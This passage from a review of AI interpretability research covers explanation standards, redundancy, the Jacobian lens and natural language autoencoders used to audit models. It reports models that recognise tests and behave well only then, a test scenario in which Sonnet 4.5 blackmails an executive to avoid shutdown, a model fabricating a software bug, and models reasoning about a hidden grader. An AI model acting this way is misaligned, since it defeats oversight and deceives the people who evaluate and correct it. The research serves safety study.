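Sutter and colleagues found a parasite of this kind in Pythia 1B. They also found one for a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried digit in two-digit addition. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, swapping in the source's carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. A map slightly more flexible than a rotation did this well in Llama 3.1 8B. But the model hardly needs the two dimensions the map found, even though they can control the answer. When Sutter and colleagues removed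 them, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

### Too little evidence and real redundancy

Another possible reason why removing those dimensions made little difference is that the carried digit was also available elsewhere. Language models can compensate for missing parts, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect. Sutter and colleagues therefore accept that their result is strong evidence but not proof.

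*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of redundancy. An input *X* is 0 or 1, two units *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit is enough by itself to make the output equal *X*. Suppose both values of *X* are equally common, and one tests each circuit by setting the units outside it to 0. In addition to the ordinary output, one could ask what happens when an experimenter sets *A* to 0, *A* to 1, *B* to 0 or *B* to 1. The average errors are:

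| Circuit | Ordinary output only | All five questions |
|---|---|---|
| neither unit | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| *A* | 0 | 0.2 |
| *B* | 0 | 0.2 |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 0 |

Three of the circuits have the same ordinary output, but the interventions can distinguish them. Setting *B* to 1 makes the network's output 1 whatever the input is, while the circuit with only *A* would still output *X*.

Preferring simple explanations would make this problem worse, because it would eliminate the circuit with both units, the only correct one, and leave the other two tied. Redundant parts have to be tested with more interventions, both on single parts and on combinations of them. This is difficult in a large network, because which parts can replace each other may depend on the input, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal the redundancy.

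Too little evidence is a different problem, which can arise even if the network has only one mechanism. If every round object in a set of photographs is a wheel, a probe that relies on roundness and one that relies on spokes do equally well. The paper recommends restricting the explanations under consideration in such cases, for instance by limiting how complex a probe can be. Adding photographs of round clocks would also help, because the two probes would give different results for them.

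The circuit search by Méloux and colleagues checked only ordinary outputs, so further interventions would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. They would not remove the whole problem, because the 159 mappings had already passed an intervention test.

### When two interpretations are the same

The number of explanations also depends on when two of them count as different. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this rule, the two algorithms for adding three numbers are different, because the network with three hidden units implements both but the one with two hidden units implements only the first.

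Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from activations. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't seem to matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. If the two models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score is

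congruity = 1 − |*s* − 1|

where *s* is the sum of the two models' rates of being closer to their own variants. If both rates are 1/2, *s* is 1 and the score is 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, *s* is 2 and the score is 0.

The researchers tested this on hand-built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of their programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task with the two names, congruity averaged at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia model families, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

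The method could save a lot of work by letting researchers study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that scores as equivalent. But researchers need a circuit first, to know which parts are safe to alter. If several circuits fit a model, the score could depend on which one the researchers chose. Sun and Toneva also note that a linear comparison may work poorly where activations lie on complicated curved surfaces.

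### Whether many explanations are a defect

Sun and Toneva argue that an interpretation must be relative to a level of description. At the coarsest level, the explanation is a single step from input to output, and every network that solves the task implements it. At the finest level, the explanation is the network's whole calculation, and few other networks share it. One network should therefore have several correct explanations, just as a program can be correctly described in summary or line by line.

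Méloux and colleagues kept the level of description and the behaviour fixed, so differences in level can't account for their results from the XOR networks. Their definition of incompatible explanations is broad, though, and covers any two that propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. For example, a unit that is an OR gate with one cut and an AND gate with another tracks how many inputs are on, and both readings follow from that. Similarly, both algorithms for adding three numbers follow from the second network copying the numbers and then adding them. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

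*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar position. Researchers can choose which questions to ask, which explanations to allow and how to measure error, and no choice is right for every purpose. Once they have chosen, it is a matter of fact which explanations have the lowest error. Identifiability is a problem even for someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm, because they still need evidence that singles it out.

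Having many explanations is therefore harmless when they predict the same result for every intervention that matters for the purpose at hand, but it is a defect when their predictions differ for an intervention that nobody has tried. In the network with two redundant units, someone who believed that the circuit contained only *A* might switch off *A* to stop a dangerous behaviour, and the behaviour would continue through *B*.

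## Standards for a sound interpretability explanation

The explanation that mentions only unit *A* predicts the network's ordinary output perfectly, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think an explanation should match what happens inside the network at every step. Others judge it by whether it helps with a practical task or stays consistent with the network's behaviour in many situations.

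### Extracting the explanation a network contains

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks can do well on inputs they have never seen only because training has built regularities from the data into them. They hold that these regularities already amount to an explanation of the network's behaviour, which researchers can extract. A researcher's account is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer, whereas behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. If a network adds three numbers by first calculating *a* + *b*, an algorithm that starts with *b* + *c* is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

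They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

- Model-level: it explains the network itself, which produces probabilities for the next token, and not the surrounding software that picks a token or searches the web.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this test because there is no aether.
- Causal-mechanistic: it traces a chain of causes without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law but leaves out the vibrating atoms that move further apart.
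- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

The third condition rules out explanations that only state a purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood." "This unit is for detecting wheels" is therefore not a mechanistic explanation, even if it is true under a function-based theory of content. A researcher would also have to explain how curve units activate the wheel unit and how the wheel unit affects the car unit.

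Several explanations may meet all four conditions. To choose among them, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a list of virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give most weight to simplicity, to fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when forming the explanation) and to being hard to vary. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

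log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k*(*E*) measures its complexity. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, "wheel" correctly predicts whether the unit is active in all but the 20 that show round clocks. If the explanation gives each of its predictions a probability of 98%, the first term is about −141 bits. Adding "or round clock" makes every prediction correct and raises the term to 0. Even if the addition costs 20 bits of complexity, it is clearly worth making. With only one clock among the photographs, "wheel" would lose only about 11 bits, and the addition would not pay. The rule therefore discourages exceptions for isolated cases and allows them for regular ones. It applies to what activates the unit, though, and doesn't say whether the response to clocks is an error.

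The idea that a network contains one explanation to extract is harder to defend. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories were not roughly true. They use it to argue that a network predicting new cases very well must contain something close to the truth about its data, and that an account predicting the network's activations very well must be close to the explanation inside it.

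Both steps have counterexamples. The transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted new solar systems almost perfectly, yet its force predictions followed no single law. One small XOR network had 159 mappings that passed every intervention test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves mention two published explanations of one model that both seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that this is why the virtues are needed. But simplicity would favour the wrong circuit in the network with two redundant units. The virtues are useful for deciding which explanation to test next, but less reliable as a substitute for testing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals, including how much precision they need. They add that the project rests on a conjecture they don't try to prove, that people can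 understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour.

### Judging an explanation by what it helps people do

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering of networks. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, whose objective results should indicate progress towards a larger goal. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting and probes, and developing new ones only when those fail.

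The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda points out that this simple form of steering worked better than more complex methods.

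The team uses its own work on sparse autoencoders as a cautionary example. For much of 2024, it tried to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given error meant for the usefulness of the features. The team says it learned far more from practical tests, such as whether classifiers built on the features worked better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not.

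*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also judges explanations relative to a purpose. Both approaches make it easy to tell when an explanation has failed.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind team, warns of Goodhart's law, which says that the harder people optimise a measure, the less reliably it tracks what they care about. The team guards against this by asking in advance whether success on a task would convince them they had made progress, and choosing another task if it would not. This helps with badly chosen tasks, but a good result can still be ambiguous. On its own, a rise from 0% to 8% could mean that steering stopped the model from recognising tests, or that it made the model more careless in general. Only in the first case would the higher rate be a better guide to how the model behaves in use. To tell the two apart, researchers have to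 find out what the direction represents, so the pragmatic standard still depends on claims about content.

A commenter on the team's post also objected that people like Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. The team doesn't ask others to give up ambitious reverse-engineering, and it allows exploratory projects as long as researchers check them against something objective.

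### Behaviour across contexts

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that evidence from inside a network is too fragile to settle questions such as whether a language model has beliefs. Researchers have looked for a "truth direction" that separates activations for true sentences from those for false ones. An early probe for this direction failed on negated sentences. Later probes generalised better, but even an accurate one might be tracking what experts believe instead of what is true, since the two usually coincide.

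Friedman and Duede are most concerned about the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, where accepting means treating the claim as good enough to act on. Suppose a language model plans a delivery route on the assumption that a bridge can carry 20 tonnes. Whether this assumption is a belief or an acceptance, the state that represents it may be accurate, fit with the model's other states and guide the plan. A belief should respond to evidence, such as an inspection report. The stakes, such as whether the vehicle carries gravel or schoolchildren, can change acceptance but should not change belief. A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" would not distinguish belief from acceptance.

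They therefore want researchers to combine internal methods with severe tests of behaviour in many "ecological" contexts, meaning contexts that reflect the range of situations in which people use the model. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it.

Behaviour can be misleading too. Sonnet 4.5 passed Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised them, so more tests of the same kind would have given the same false reassurance. Two networks can also give identical answers while calculating the time to contact in different ways. Friedman and Duede can reply that they want to add behavioural tests to internal ones, not replace the internal ones. The bridge example also suggests choosing tests for which two accounts of the internal state predict different behaviour.

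Williams and colleagues similarly argue that behaviour is good evidence about a mechanism when researchers look for unexpected errors, edge cases and patterns of breakdown instead of only scoring success. They also argue that an internal part explains something only once researchers have shown what it contributes to behaviour.

Williams and colleagues, like Sun and Toneva, think that one network can have correct explanations at several levels, much as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one as the true level. They reject the search for one correct way to divide up a network, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a unique explanation to find. Williams and colleagues also ask researchers to distinguish vehicles (the internal states that carry a representation) from contents (what those states represent). For example, a direction that is active during deception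 may not represent deception.

Despite this pluralism, Williams and colleagues require evidence that the parts an explanation names have the causal roles it gives them, even when someone finds the explanation useful.

### What each view of representation has to show

None of these authors says what advocates of the constructivist and ecological views should each have to show. The following demands are inferred from the two views and the experiments on them, and are not an established standard.

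A claim that a network holds a hypothesis should show:

- Alternatives: the activations represent at least two states of the world that are compatible with the input.
- Revision: evidence for one alternative strengthens it and weakens the others, and changing the strength of an alternative by hand changes the effect of further evidence.
- Possible error: the network sometimes favours the wrong alternative, and correcting the activations improves the output.

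A claim that a network detects structure should give:

- A pattern: a description of what the network responds to in its input that doesn't just repeat the label.
- A range: the inputs over which that pattern occurs only when the relevant state of the world holds.

Evidence for either kind of claim should show that the network uses the state, that the result beats a suitable null model, and that the claim holds up against at least one serious rival explanation.

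Calling a state a hypothesis adds nothing to saying that it carries information unless we specify the alternatives. We also need to specify the range of inputs that a claim of detection covers. Otherwise the claim is hard to refute, because any failure can be dismissed as an unusual input. For tau, the range includes objects that approach at constant speed and excludes swelling balloons.

The two kinds of claim also predict different errors. A detector should make most of its errors outside its stated range. A network that forms hypotheses should also make errors on ordinary inputs when the evidence is poor, and those errors should favour whatever was common in training. Both kinds of claim could be true of different states in the same network, which might detect a verb's subject and also weigh two readings of a sentence.

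### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a large study of its Claude models and a good test case for these standards. According to global workspace theory, information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when many processes can use it at once. The researchers claim that language models have a small set of representations with a similar role. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

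They find these representations by asking what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Let *h*(ℓ, *t*) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text. A small change to it alters the final layer's vectors at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each number in a final vector changes with each number in *h*(ℓ, *t*). The Jacobian lens uses an average of these tables:

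*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

The average is over positions *t*, the same or later positions *t*′, and 1,000 prompts similar to the pre-training text. It separates a general tendency to express a concept from effects that occur only in particular contexts. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.4 in five others. Its average effect is 0, so the lens doesn't associate it with spiders. The lens would associate a direction with spiders if it raised the score by 0.5 in all six prompts.

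To read an activation vector *h*, the researchers calculate

softmax(*W* norm(*J*(ℓ)*h*))

where norm rescales the vector, *W* is the model's own table for turning a final vector into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token also gets its own direction in activation space at each layer.

The researchers number the layers by depth, from 0 to 100. In about the first third, the lists are mostly noise. Between layers 38 and 92, they often contain concepts that are neither in the prompt nor about to appear in the output, and the same concepts tend to stay near the top for several tokens. In the last few layers, the lists show the token the model is about to produce. When Claude Opus 4.5 read "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and the answer,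 49, only near the end.

To find out whether the model uses such concepts, the researchers swapped them. When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that is not in the prompt, and the model answers 8. Let *V* contain the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let *c* be the activation vector's two coordinates along them. The swap replaces *h* with

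*h* + *V*(*σ*(*c*) − *c*)

where *σ* exchanges the two coordinates. If they were 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", they become 0.5 and 3, while everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer was 6.

The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that depend on an unstated concept, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the top prediction for 54% of the questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, and for 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another experiment, replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

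### How the lens study meets the demands

The swaps are good evidence of use. The lens is also less open to one problem with alignment maps, because the researchers calculated it from general text instead of training it to make the swaps succeed.

In a further experiment, the researchers built a direction for each unstated concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could account for and a remainder. The lens part carried only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder had the intended effect in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the lens part at its normal values.

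Whether a model uses a concept it represents depends on the task, however. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it or continue the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A concept's appearance in the lens is therefore not enough to show that the model is using it for the task at hand.

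The researchers compared lens directions with two null models, random directions and a randomly rotated copy of the whole set. They also identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that seem best suited to passing lens content between positions. When they switched these heads off, the rate at which the model reported a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate.

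A network with random weights would be too easy a comparison for the swap experiments, because it couldn't answer the questions even without a swap. The case studies of unspoken thoughts need a different control. In one, "panic" appeared in the list of words as Opus 4.6 decided to fabricate a software bug. The word seems apt, but a reader who knows the story could probably find an apt word in many lists. Asking people to match unlabelled lists to transcripts would show how informative the lists are.

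The study also tests a serious rival explanation of the swaps. The direction for "spider" might contain part of the direction for "8", so the swap would change the answer directly without affecting any reasoning about animals. If so, swapping the concepts and swapping the answers should work at the same depth. Swapping the concepts instead took effect about 17% earlier, which supports the researchers' claim that the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has.

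The evidence that the model weighs alternatives is much weaker. When the model had silently counted 40 characters in a line of text, the lens showed "forty" together with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These could be competing estimates, or they could appear because the directions for different numbers are similar. One could test this by strengthening the direction for 41 and checking whether "forty" weakens.

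An experiment with ambiguous inputs suggests the model settles on one alternative. The researchers replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' starting vectors. In early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the mixture. From around layer 38, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them at some threshold. This fits a constructivist account in which the model weighs the alternatives before layer 38, but it also fits a detector with a threshold. A test of revision would add a clue, such as a mention of the Great Wall, and check whether the model then settles on China with a smaller share of China in the mixture.

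The swaps also only partly meet the requirement that error be possible, by showing that a wrong concept leads to a wrong answer. A stronger test would start with a question the model gets wrong, find the mistaken concept in the lens, and see whether replacing it with the right one corrects the answer.

The claim about what each direction detects is the least developed, because the lens defines a direction by its effect on the model's output, not by what activates it. "Animal that spins webs" describes the input in one prompt, but it isn't a general pattern that specifies spiders, and the study gives no range of inputs. The researchers acknowledge that they have not worked out what causes a concept to enter the workspace. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, this leaves a gap at the start of the causal chain.

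The study does better by the pragmatic standard. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for these and similar words cut the rate at which the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The method revealed a tendency that ordinary testing had missed. But all the runs used variants of a single scenario, and Friedman and Duede would want to see the same effect in other realistic settings.

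The lens can also miss things. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. The researchers suspect that this limit explains some of the failed swaps. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a different method, which scores longer phrases against an activation. Even a lens with a complete vocabulary could miss a well-practised bad behaviour if that behaviour bypassed the workspace, as continuing the Spanish passage did.

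### Descriptions written by another model

In a natural language autoencoder, one language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), developers commonly use these systems to audit models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, developers used them to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

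The usual measure of quality is how closely the reconstruction matches the original. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) rescales it as

(cos(*ĥ*, *h*) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. With a similarity of 0.8 and a floor of 0.5, the score is 0.6. The floor is a useful null model, but the score applies to the whole description. Suppose a description says that the model suspects a test and plans to hide a mistake. The reconstructor might recover most of the vector from the first claim, and the description would score well even if the second were invented.

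A description can also identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment in which descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses stronger evidence about whether models recognise tests. Steering a model towards or away from this recognition, and making prompts more realistic, changed the descriptions in the expected direction. These results show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but that state could represent how artificial a prompt looks rather than the thought that someone is testing the model.

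Changes to training may reduce invented claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, note that two descriptions can fit different sets of activations with the same average. Rewarding a single best guess then can't favour the more informative description. They trained the verbaliser on the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, which slowed the growth of unsupported claims in three families of models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* instead adds a direct penalty for false statements.

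Each claim in a description has to meet these demands separately. To test "plans to hide a mistake", researchers could first delete those words from the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it does, they could change the activations in the way the reconstructor associates with the claim, and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to admit the mistake. A claim such as "weighing two options" needs particular care, because the verbaliser is a language model and could produce that phrase for an activation that represents only one option.
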